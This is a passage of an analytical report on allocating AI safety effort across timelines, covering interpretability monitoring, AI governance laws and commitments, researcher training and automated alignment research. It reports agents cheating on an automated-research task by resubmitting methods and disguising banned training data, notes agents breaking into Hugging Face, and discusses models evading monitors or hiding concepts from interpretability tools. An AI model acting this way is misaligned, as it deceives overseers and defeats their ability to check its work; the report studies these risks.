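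Other methods can add more when a model's written reasoning reveals less. Suppose reading the reasoning catches 90% of harmful plans, and an interpretability tool catches 30% of the rest. The tool then raises the total from 90% to 93%. If reading the reasoning catches only 50%, the same tool raises the total to 65%, a gain five times as large.

This calculation assumes that the tool works equally well on the new models, which nobody has established. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from interpretability tools on a model that reasons in writing either. As models become harder to monitor, the case also grows stronger for safeguards that don't depend on knowing what a model is thinking, such as restricting which systems it can reach. One reader who agreed with most of Nanda's post focuses mainly on safeguards other than reading the chain of thought, and thinks the AIs most in need of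 control are reasonably likely to reason in a form that people can't observe.

### Would the tools still work on a different timeline?

On a short timeline, researchers need tools they can quickly apply to new models, and the J-lens is quick to apply. Anthropic has released its code, and Nanda's group built a version for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from just 25 short text samples. The group also tried it on a model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight high-end chips.

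The tool transferred to Qwen better than the findings did. The group reproduced several of Anthropic's results, some only weakly, but could not reproduce those on poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks this might be because Qwen is less capable or because his group made mistakes. Auditors would therefore need to test a tool on each new model before relying on it, and this testing takes longer than an hour.

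If timelines are long, developers will have more chances to change how models work. Some future models may reason in lists of numbers that they never turn into words. Nanda thinks interpretability could be especially valuable for such models, but warns that extensive training might move their internal concepts far from human language. Tools that translate activations into words could then stop working. Researchers would still have the skills to build new tools, and could test them on models with known hidden behaviours, as AuditBench does.

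AI systems can already do part of this work. A coding agent produced most of the J-lens replication from the paper, although Nanda recommends checking such work carefully. More AI effort doesn't guarantee progress. Karvonen and colleagues left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve how their predictor used each interpretability tool, but it found no improvement. Nanda says he can't predict what huge numbers of human-level AI researchers might achieve.

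### Could the findings make AI more dangerous?

Better knowledge of how models work could help developers make them more capable. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the part of Claude that the J-lens reads, the model still wrote fluently but lost nearly all its ability to reason in several steps. A developer might use that finding to look for ways to strengthen reasoning. None of the experiments described here did so, and the danger seems smaller than that of research aimed directly at capabilities. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish such research.

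Interpretability could also speed up AI adoption. Amodei notes that companies keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. Removing that obstacle would be good if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, people might hand critical systems to an AI they wrongly believed they understood.

Training against the tools' results is probably a more serious risk. If developers penalise a model whenever the J-lens shows "fraud", the model might stop committing fraud, or it might learn to represent fraud in a way the lens can't detect. In the reflection experiment, training changed both the model's behaviour and what appeared in the lens, and the two changes were connected. Developers can't assume they always will be, so they would be wise to keep some interpretability tools out of training and use them only for audits.

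## Can governance institutions be built in time to matter?

A company that finds signs of deception when auditing a model can still keep using it, and competition gives the company a reason to. Agencies, laws and international agreements can limit the company's control over that decision. But they take years to build, so they could be useless if transformative AI arrives in 2027.

### Rules and the capacity to make them

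Some governance work aims at a particular rule, such as a deadline for reporting serious accidents. Other work builds the institutional capacity governments need to write, enforce and revise any rule. This capacity includes expert staff, channels for reporting problems, legal powers to demand information or order changes, and forums where countries can negotiate.

Sarma and colleagues call such capacity robust because it doesn't depend on a particular technical architecture or arrival date. A rule about how companies train language models may become irrelevant if a different technology overtakes those models, but an official who knows how to question a developer's safety claims will still be useful.

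The RAND report also compares the consequences of preparing too early and too late. A government that hires experts in the 2020s has paid for them early if transformative AI arrives in 2050, but it can use them in the meantime. If it hires nobody and the technology arrives in the early 2030s, it may have to deal with dangerous systems without safeguards. This comparison can mislead, because people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Hasty restrictions also cause losses that nobody can count, such as research that never happens. The argument therefore supports hiring experts more strongly than it supports restricting developers early.

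Events in the EU have partly tested the claim about capacity. The AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

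The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A general power to ask questions still covered such incidents, but a list of specific dangers might have left them out.

Verifying what companies report takes more staff than requesting the information. Uuk summarises an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The non-profit Pour Demain wrote that report and also helped to organise the letter, so the two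 assessments are not independent.

### How long governments take

The AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that these companies must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are especially relevant if timelines are short, because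 the most dangerous model may then be one that a company uses for research but hasn't released.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require independent audits of large developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's whistleblower rules and a duty to file disclosures with the state begin in January 2027. The duties to maintain a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

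| Measure | Year or month of the law | Start | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models | 2024 | 2 August 2026 | Two years |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | One year |
| Illinois's independent audits | July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 18 months |
| EU rules for high-risk uses of AI | 2024 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | More than three years |

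The EU's powers already exist, so they are in time for every current forecast. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, a month before the earliest date that Lifland and colleagues extrapolated for a Superhuman AI Researcher. But companies have 30 days after the end of each quarter to file their summaries, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so a summary for January to March would not be due until the end of April.

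Illinois's audits may well come too late. Lifland and colleagues forecast a 35 to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before the audits begin, while Ord forecasts a chance below 10% that transformative AI does. The audits could still help on a short timeline where transformative AI arrives in 2029, although companies might not complete the first ones until late 2028.

A new law would take longer still. If one passed in mid-2027 and needed one to two years to take effect, it would start between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Governments can also change a law before it applies. New York rewrote the RAISE Act three months after its governor signed it, to bring it closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and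 credit scoring. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

State laws also face a federal threat. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Mondaq. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the order does not override state law by itself. New York was still preparing to enforce its act in November 2026, when it opened a registration portal for developers and its Attorney General announced an AI unit.

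Anyone who wants to affect what happens in 2027 should therefore concentrate on powers that governments already have or will have within weeks. They could join the offices that hold these powers or help those offices decide what to ask companies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This fits the advice of Sarma and colleagues to start immediately with whatever governments can do quickly, because slower preparations may not be ready in time.

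### Commitments that wait for evidence

Developers and governments can tie safeguards to what a model can do, so that they don't have to predict when a capability will arrive. In a conditional commitment, a developer promises that if a model reaches a specified capability, the developer will put a specified safeguard in place before going further. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon until outside testers have tried and failed to get past the model's safeguards. The promise applies as soon as the capability appears and restricts nothing if it never does.

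Sarma and colleagues propose matching each policy to the evidence relevant to it. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so security rules should respond to demonstrated capabilities rather than wait for a product launch. Retraining schemes for workers can respond to observed job losses, as long as governments have set them up beforehand.

In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that certain capabilities or patterns of incidents should automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. The proposal is designed for uncertainty about whether AI progress will slow, continue or accelerate, but Xavier does not test it empirically.

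The RAND report is more sceptical of automatic triggers. AI systems have already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what they mean when a model reaches them, as METR and Anthropic did over Anthropic's early warning threshold. One compromise is for the safeguard to apply by default once the threshold is reached, and for any official or chief executive who wants to waive it to do so publicly and give reasons.

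Conditional commitments need no forecast, but the cost of keeping them depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose an early-warning test gives a developer w months' notice of a dangerous capability, and the necessary safeguard takes s months to build. If s is larger than w, then

length of pause = s − w

Suppose the warning comes when a model is halfway to the dangerous level. If capabilities double every eight months, the developer has eight months' notice, and a safeguard that takes a year requires a four-month pause. If they double every four months, the same safeguard requires an eight-month pause. A developer with a six-month lead could take the first pause and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead during the second.

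### Two voluntary promises

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may build a similar system a few months later, and the pause will have achieved little. Mengesha, who describes company policies before the revision, notes that Anthropic had already allowed for weaker safeguards if another developer crossed a capability threshold without them. Mengesha approves of commitments that openly depend on what others do, but thinks this one relaxed Anthropic's obligations without making anyone better prepared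 for a crisis.

The revised policy gives the least protection in a close race. Suppose three companies are within two months of one another and all follow Anthropic's new rule. None has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if all three would prefer to pause together. Each could promise to pause if the other two did, but that too would require an institution able to check that all three had stopped.

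Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, according to the company's page on the policy. These have been useful, because METR based much of its 2026 criticism of the company on them. But even with these documents, Anthropic still decides whether to stop, and it has now said that it might carry on without adequate safeguards.

Seven months later, on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump. Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

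An accord like this can be reached quickly, and because several rivals sign it together, no company has to go first. However, its reported terms mostly describe how a company should organise itself, so a company could follow them and still carry on despite its auditor's warnings. Anthropic's revision also gives reason to doubt that a company would keep a voluntary promise once doing so meant falling behind.

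State laws can turn some voluntary promises into legal duties. Companies began writing safety frameworks voluntarily, and New York's RAISE Act will let the state fine a large developer for breaking its published framework. According to National Law Review, the framework must cover subjects such as deployment decisions and the security of model weights. But the company still seems free to choose much of what it promises, and it can change the framework if it publishes and justifies the change within 30 days. Anthropic could probably have made the same revision under the Act.

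New York's fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.006% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion.

### How institutions can do harm

Regulators sometimes end up serving the companies they regulate, which is known as regulatory capture. Even without capture, a rule can favour large companies. A compliance cost of $5 million a year is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 5% for one that earns $100 million. New York avoids some of this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and Illinois's audit requirement has the same threshold, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

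Even with a revenue threshold, companies can still influence officials who rely on them for information or future jobs. For the proposed registry of emergency plans, Mengesha recommends an independent technical panel with rotating members, so that companies have less time to win them over. In Illinois, each developer hires its own auditor, so it could look for a lenient one. The state could instead assign auditors from an approved list.

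Rules can also become fixed around today's technology. The RAISE Act identifies powerful models by the number of calculations used in training, including later fine-tuning. Xavier warns that a rule tied only to training scale is likely to be incomplete, because models also improve when they use more computing power to answer a question. Better algorithms also reduce the number of calculations needed to train a model to a given capability. At the historical rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 1/64 of that in four years, so a developer could reach it without coming under the act. The most capable models would presumably still be above the threshold, but some that would count as dangerous today would not.

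Reviewing governance arrangements often would help, and Xavier suggests doing so every three or six months. If the length of task that AI can manage doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews but less than threefold between six-monthly ones. Legislatures can't rewrite laws that often, but they can set the aim and delegate the technical standards to an agency. New York's AI act has a section on rulemaking authority. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the state's new AI office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for reporting incidents.

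Delegated standards may arrive late, as they did for the EU's high-risk rules. Lawmakers could guard against this with a simple fallback rule that takes effect on a fixed date unless the agency has a better one ready.

Some rules mainly burden cautious developers. When a state enforces each company's own framework, a company that promises more can be penalized for more. A company that monitors its models closely will also find more incidents to report, and may look more dangerous than one that hardly checks. Governments can reduce this problem by setting minimum standards for every framework and by punishing concealment instead of disclosure. Audits and whistleblower channels, such as the one the AI Office has opened, make concealment riskier.

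Cautious companies also lose out if careless ones can avoid the rules by moving elsewhere. The RAISE Act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates in New York, wherever the company is based. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, so a large developer could hardly afford to avoid all three. Foreign developers that do no business in these states are still not covered.

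Finally, a government strong enough to stop a dangerous AI project may be strong enough to take it over. If alignment is easy, officials who controlled the most powerful AI could use it against their opponents. One remedy is to divide the powers. In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services administers the RAISE Act, and the Attorney General can seek penalties. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help review the companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital, so its independence will depend partly on its donors. Lawmakers can also let officials inspect models but not run them for other purposes, and make emergency powers expire unless the legislature renews them. These limits work only while courts and legislatures can enforce them.

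### Judging governance in the four scenarios

Institutional capacity helps appreciably in three of the four test scenarios, though in the one with short timelines and easy alignment this is largely because governments have already started building it. Specific rules are less robust, since a rule that suits one scenario may come too late or be obsolete in another.

If timelines are short and alignment is easy, incident reports and the EU's powers could help governments notice misuse or theft and limit the damage. The benefit would probably be modest while the new offices were still hiring. Concentrated state power is also most worrying in this scenario, because the checks on it would be as new as the powers.

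If timelines are short and alignment is hard, a company could hand its research over to a misaligned AI between two quarterly filings, and the company can report only the misbehaviour it has noticed. Institutions would help mainly if a survivable accident came first and some official already had the legal authority, expert staff and political support to order a halt. Few governments are likely to have all three in 2027.

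If timelines are long and alignment is easy, governments have time to hire people, try out rules and correct their mistakes. But regulatory capture and outdated rules also have longer to do damage. A bad rule that lasts 15 years does far more harm than one that transformative AI makes obsolete after 18 months, so review dates matter most in this scenario.

If timelines are long and alignment is hard, countries may need to slow down together, and each will want proof that the others are complying. Mengesha describes similar cooperation in other fields. International health rules oblige countries to report certain threats by a deadline, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has standard categories for nuclear incidents, so governments don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. These arrangements built up trust over decades. For AI, Canada has proposed an international Technology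 Stability Board, and Uuk summarises an open letter calling for the EU to support it. If countries needed ten years to make such a board effective, it would be ready in about 2036, two years before Ord's median date for transformative AI.

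## Is training new researchers worthwhile if timelines may be short?

Much AI safety work is short of qualified people. Companies struggle to hire security staff, evaluators fall behind new models, and the EU's AI Office may be understaffed. Training could fill these gaps, but it is slow. Someone who takes a first course in January 2027 will probably not have a job in the field before January 2028. On Lifland and colleagues' forecast, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI may well exist by then.

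### From a first course to independent research

Newcomers often begin with an introductory course, which takes a few weeks or months and usually fits alongside a job or degree. Longterm Wiki reports that 37% of the 2022 cohort of BlueDot, an organisation that runs such courses, work full-time in AI safety. That figure is second-hand, and people who take these courses may already be planning to change careers.

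A research fellowship usually comes next. MATS, one of the best known, pairs fellows with experienced researchers for 12 weeks. In summer 2026, it offered a $15,000 stipend, housing and $12,000 for computing. MATS runs at least three cohorts a year, so a successful applicant may wait up to four months for the next one.

Fellows then have to find work. MATS found that 61% of scholars who had continued into an extension phase in spring 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months. A beginner who finished a course in March 2027 and a fellowship in August could therefore have a job by January 2028.

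Learning to do research independently takes longer, probably years. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who considered "research taste" perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach. Research taste is the ability to choose promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. Some interviewees said a three-month project was often too short to show whether a fellow could work without close supervision.

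### How many people work on AI safety?

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and 500 did governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The number of technical workers had been growing by about 21% a year. Another year at that rate would have brought it to about 725, but no newer count of this kind seems to exist.

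The analysis estimates staff numbers from the websites of organisations found through Google and an AI research tool. It lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A reader from a research centre listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Another reader expected the analysis to undercount overall, because many academics and others work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations.

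Figures from MATS also suggest that either the 2025 count is too low or one programme supplies a large share of the field. MATS says it has had 446 fellows in four years and that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. That would be roughly 360 people, or about a third of the 2025 count. MATS also says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety organisations, including Apollo Research.

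### What would graduates have done otherwise?

The 80% figure doesn't show how many people MATS added to the field. If 80 of every 100 fellows now work in safety and 50 of them would have done so anyway, the programme added 30. It may have added fewer if some of those 30 took jobs that equally good applicants would otherwise have got.

Surveys of alumni can't settle whether training new researchers is worthwhile. MATS received 123 responses to a survey in 2025, but engaged or successful alumni were more likely to respond. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to the field, but a stronger CV may only move one candidate ahead of another.

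MATS also asked the scholars of winter 2023–24 how they would have spent the winter without it. That is the right question, but nobody can check the answers. Tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better comparison. MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort, about 120 offers and a waiting list of about 63 others. If most of those 63 were working in AI safety a year later, the programme would deserve less credit for its graduates' careers.

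Applications to MATS are poor predictors of fellows' performance. In three earlier cohorts, they explained only 8 to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, and a coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. MATS is therefore probably rejecting some people who would do well, though it has no ratings of rejected applicants to confirm this.

Even a programme that only brings people into the field sooner could be valuable. Suppose it lets someone start work in January 2027 instead of January 2028. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, that person works for two years instead of one. If it arrives at the end of 2037, they work for 11 years instead of 10.

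### The discount on slow work

A doctorate, a new research field or a programme for students may take five years to pay off, the same as Ord's book. On Ord's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, such work must be 1.25 times as good as a quick alternative to justify the wait. If there is an even chance that it arrives before the work pays off, the work must be twice as good.

Forethought's essay adds an important qualification. Ord expects AI safety to be less neglected later, so direct work does more good now, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If p is the chance that transformative AI arrives first, and n is how many times as much good a unit of work does now as it would do later, then

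required advantage = n/(1 − p)

If the number of technical researchers keeps growing by 21% a year, it will be 2.6 times as large in five years. If doubling the field also halves what one more person adds, an extra person now adds 2.6 times as much as one will then, so n is 2.6. To break even, the slow project must be 3.2 times as good as the quick one on Ord's forecast, or 5.2 times as good if there is a 50% chance of being too late.

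A good training programme might meet that threshold, because one organiser can bring in many researchers. But the estimate of n assumes that the field will grow anyway, and it grows partly because people run such programmes. If everyone switched to quick projects, safety work would remain neglected and newcomers would be more valuable in five years than the formula implies. Wiblin reports that Ord rejects blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two.

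### Who could be ready in time?

This discount treats a project as either in time or too late, but a trained researcher contributes every month from starting work until transformative AI arrives. The table shows the number of those months for four people who begin in January 2027. The four months for an engineer and the five years for a student are guesses.

| Person | Months before useful work | AI arrives at end of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2035 |
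|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced engineer who moves into safety | 4 | 8 | 32 | 104 |
| New fellow | 8 | 4 | 28 | 100 |
| Beginner who takes a course first | 12 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Student at the start of a degree | 60 | 0 | 0 | 48 |

Outreach to students achieves almost nothing in the 2027 column. Forethought agrees that outreach to school and university students is worth much less if AI research is automated in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045. Forethought also expects a shortage of people on the shortest timelines. There would be no time then to train anyone from scratch, so the field would have to recruit people who already have most of the skills.

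According to MATS, turning a safety idea into part of a commercial model takes senior engineering skills, and AI companies mostly give this work to their own engineers, who know the systems. A security specialist at a bank could probably move into AI safety too. In governance, employers most want people who understand policy and have worked in government, so an experienced official who learns about AI may be useful sooner than an AI researcher who has to learn how a legislature works.

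Moving experienced engineers to safety teams is quick, but it adds less over the long run than training new researchers. Each engineer who moves leaves a gap elsewhere, and only a limited number are willing to move. If timelines are long, today's students will have become experienced staff by 2035.

### AI systems that do safety research

The table assumes that human work keeps its value until transformative AI arrives, but AI systems may take over some of it earlier. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could find training methods that make other models behave better.

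They chose ten failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes and shared the result. For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was

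share of gap closed = (new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if any single benchmark shows no improvement. A separate check rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

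Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents cost roughly $128 for that time (about $4 an hour each), not counting the chips used to train the models, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

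Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, against an average of 20% for six human proposals. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so the other five must have done much worse than that one. The comparison also favoured the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, while the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas.

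Human guidance didn't help either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. All the agents had read the same survey of published research, so even those that chose their own direction were using human ideas. The experiment only tested whether a researcher or the agents should choose the starting point, on problems with a clear score.

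### Are new people worth less or more?

These results weaken the case for training people to run standard experiments. In 2024, AI companies wanted experienced experimenters to clear a backlog, according to *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. By late 2025, the employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for such work within two to five years. A student who starts a degree now might graduate just as agents start doing this work better and more cheaply.

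AI may also take over some of the most important alignment work. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The test covered only ten chosen failures, so it doesn't show that a weaker model can align a stronger one in general.

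But somebody had to choose those ten failures and decide how to measure them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research has no such clear test of success. Even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone, they could produce a convincing safety case with serious errors that neither they nor their overseers notice. People would then trust the next system when they shouldn't.

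The agents also sometimes cheated, which is easier to define than such errors. Monitors detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but some tried to disguise banned training data. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the agents tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. It warns that this may not hold for future models.

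Suppose a project takes 80 hours of experiments and 20 hours of choosing the question and checking the results. If AI does the experiments, someone who is good at choosing questions and checking results can complete up to five projects in the time that one used to take. Someone who can only run experiments has little left to offer. AI could take over much of the checking as well, as the monitors in Anthropic's study already did. But if alignment is hard, the monitors may make the same mistakes as the agents or hide what they find, so people still need to be able to check the monitors.

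Judgement takes researchers the longest to learn, and they usually learn it by doing the work that agents are taking over. Ord similarly says in the interview with Wiblin that a researcher who delegates a four-hour task misses the understanding they would have gained from doing it. MATS found that junior engineers often accept poor AI-written code that senior engineers would correct. Training programmes could have fellows reproduce some results by hand and look for errors planted in automated research, which would probably prepare them better than teaching them to run more experiments.

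### Mentors and graduates who build stronger AI

Training takes time from senior researchers, whom the field can least spare. Employers in the MATS interviews said each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations hire very selectively even when they have money. Suppose a fellow takes five hours of a mentor's time each week for 12 weeks, and an hour of the mentor's research is worth five of the fellow's. The mentor then gives up research worth 300 hours of the fellow's work, or seven and a half full-time weeks. A graduate who stays in the field for years easily makes up for that, but one who is still looking for a job when transformative AI arrives may not.

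More fellowship places won't relieve the shortage if employers can't supervise the graduates. Training research managers and preparing experienced researchers to supervise others would help more. Some employers also suggested four-week work trials, which could screen four to five times as many candidates as a fellowship. Candidates would produce less research, but employers would more quickly find people who need little supervision.

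A second risk is that graduates use their skills to make AI more capable. In a 2024 survey, MATS found that three alumni were working or interning on AI capabilities. That is a small share, as the survey's main results came from 72 people. But those 72 were only 46% of those eligible, and alumni who had left safety may have been less likely to reply. If four graduates in every 100 work on capabilities and 80 work on safety, the programme does net harm only if the average capabilities researcher does more than 20 times as much harm as the average safety researcher does good. That seems unlikely, especially as companies could probably have hired other capable people instead.

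New researchers who take safety jobs may still do work that doesn't make AI safer. If alignment is hard, for example, training a model to score well on deception tests may only hide the problem. Programmes for new researchers can reduce this danger by teaching them to look for failures that nobody has measured yet.

### Which parts of the pipeline are robust?

Moving experienced people into safety does some good in all four test scenarios. They can work on security and misuse if alignment is easy, and check automated research or help run outside evaluations if it is hard. They would need to start within months to help in 2027. Preparing more senior people to mentor is nearly as robust, because they can supervise both AI agents and junior colleagues, though learning to manage takes time from their own research.

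Fellowships pay off across timelines for people who need only the final step into the field, but much less reliably for beginners. Outreach to students pays off mainly if timelines are long. It is a reasonable bet on Ord's forecast, but on Lifland and colleagues' forecast it has a large chance of producing nothing in time.

Slow training programmes can lose less of their value under short timelines if students do useful research while they train. In the 2024 MATS extension, 75% of scholars published results in some form, such as a paper, blog post or piece of software. A doctoral student who publishes a usable tool in the first year has contributed something even if transformative AI arrives in the second.

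## How should a field divide effort between robust work and bets?

The funder in the worked example had a single unit of effort, and the bet beat the robust option by 3.2 points to 3. If every further unit did as much good as the first, the whole field should make the same bet. But the tenth team working on an emergency safeguard will probably achieve much less than the first, which could choose the best ideas and people.

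### A budget with diminishing returns

The next table extends the invented payoffs to four kinds of specialist work, each useful in only one scenario. The bet is the specialist work for the short, hard scenario.

| | Short, easy | Short, hard | Long, easy | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Specialist's payoff (a) | 5 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Robust work's payoff | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
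| Robust work's relative efficiency (r = 3/a) | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Suppose that each doubling of effort in a scenario adds the same amount of good. This is the assumption behind the earlier estimates of neglectedness, where doubling the field halved what one more person added. The value of a whole budget is then

value = the sum, over all scenarios, of p · a · ln(x + r · R)

Here p is the scenario's probability, x is the specialist effort aimed at it, and R is the robust effort, which counts in every scenario. The bracketed term is the total effort that counts in that scenario, measured in units of specialist work.

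If the field does no robust work, one more unit of specialist work on a scenario adds p · a/x. The best split makes this equal in all four scenarios, because otherwise the field could gain by moving effort from one to another. The specialists' shares are then proportional to p · a, which gives 14% for short and easy, 44% for short and hard, 17% for long and easy, and 25% for long and hard.

If the field now moves one small unit of effort from a specialist to robust work, that unit counts as 0.6 of a specialist unit in the first scenario, 0.19 in the second, 0.75 in the third and 0.5 in the fourth. Since a specialist unit is worth the same in every scenario, the robust unit is worth the sum of these, about 2.04 specialist units. Some robust work is therefore worthwhile whenever its relative efficiencies add up to more than 1. In this example, that would be true even if robust work produced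 only 1.5 points in each scenario instead of 3.

As robust work grows, it covers three of the scenarios well enough that their specialists are no longer worth paying for. It is less than a fifth as efficient as the bet in the short, hard scenario, so the bet keeps a share. If the total budget is 1, the bet gets 1 − R, and apart from a constant the value is

4 ln R + 3.2 ln(1 − 0.8125R)

This is highest when 4/R = 2.6/(1 − 0.8125R), which gives R = 4/5.85. The best split is therefore about 68% for robust work and 32% for the bet, although the bet is the better choice when there is only one unit to allocate.

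### What the 68% depends on

The exact shape of the curve matters little. If returns fell more slowly, so that quadrupling the effort in a scenario doubled the good it did, robust work would still get 66% of the effort. The forecast and the bet's leverage matter much more. The next table gives the best share for robust work when the probability of the short, hard scenario is 5% (implied by Ord's forecast), 20% (the worked example) or 33% (the top of the range implied by Lifland and colleagues).

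| Probability of short, hard | Bet's payoff 10 | Bet's payoff 16 | Bet's payoff 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| 20% | 95% | 68% | 36% |
| 33% | 72% | 48% | 22% |

Even where the bet is far better for a single unit of effort, as in the bottom right-hand corner, robust work still gets about a fifth of the budget. This is partly because the logarithm makes it infinitely bad to leave any scenario with no effort. In practice, other people are already working on every scenario. If they supply as much effort in each one as the funder's whole budget could buy, the best robust share falls from 68% to 62%. If they supply five times as much, it falls to 39%, and at twelve times the funder should put everything into the bet. Large funders therefore have a stronger reason to diversify than small ones.

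The model also assumes that robust work is finished in time. Much of the training, institution-building and high-level security work that people call robust would not be ready for transformative AI in 2027. If none of it helped in the two short scenarios, the best share of effort for robust work would drop to 33%, with 14% going to specialists for the short, easy scenario, 44% to the bet and 8% to specialists for the long, hard scenario.

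The field may also run out of good robust projects. If it could usefully spend only 40% of its budget on them, about 49% should go to the bet and 11% to specialists for the long, hard scenario.

Some work doesn't have diminishing returns at the start. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by the head of a think tank that lobbies on AI risk, argues that a single meeting with a policymaker achieves almost nothing, and that people act only after hearing the same message several times from independent sources. Its author wants funders to stop rejecting governance projects for duplicating one another. If it takes five organisations to change a minister's mind, funding two in each of two countries may not change either minister's mind. In that case the formula above gives the wrong answer, and a funder should pay for enough organisations in one country or for none at all.

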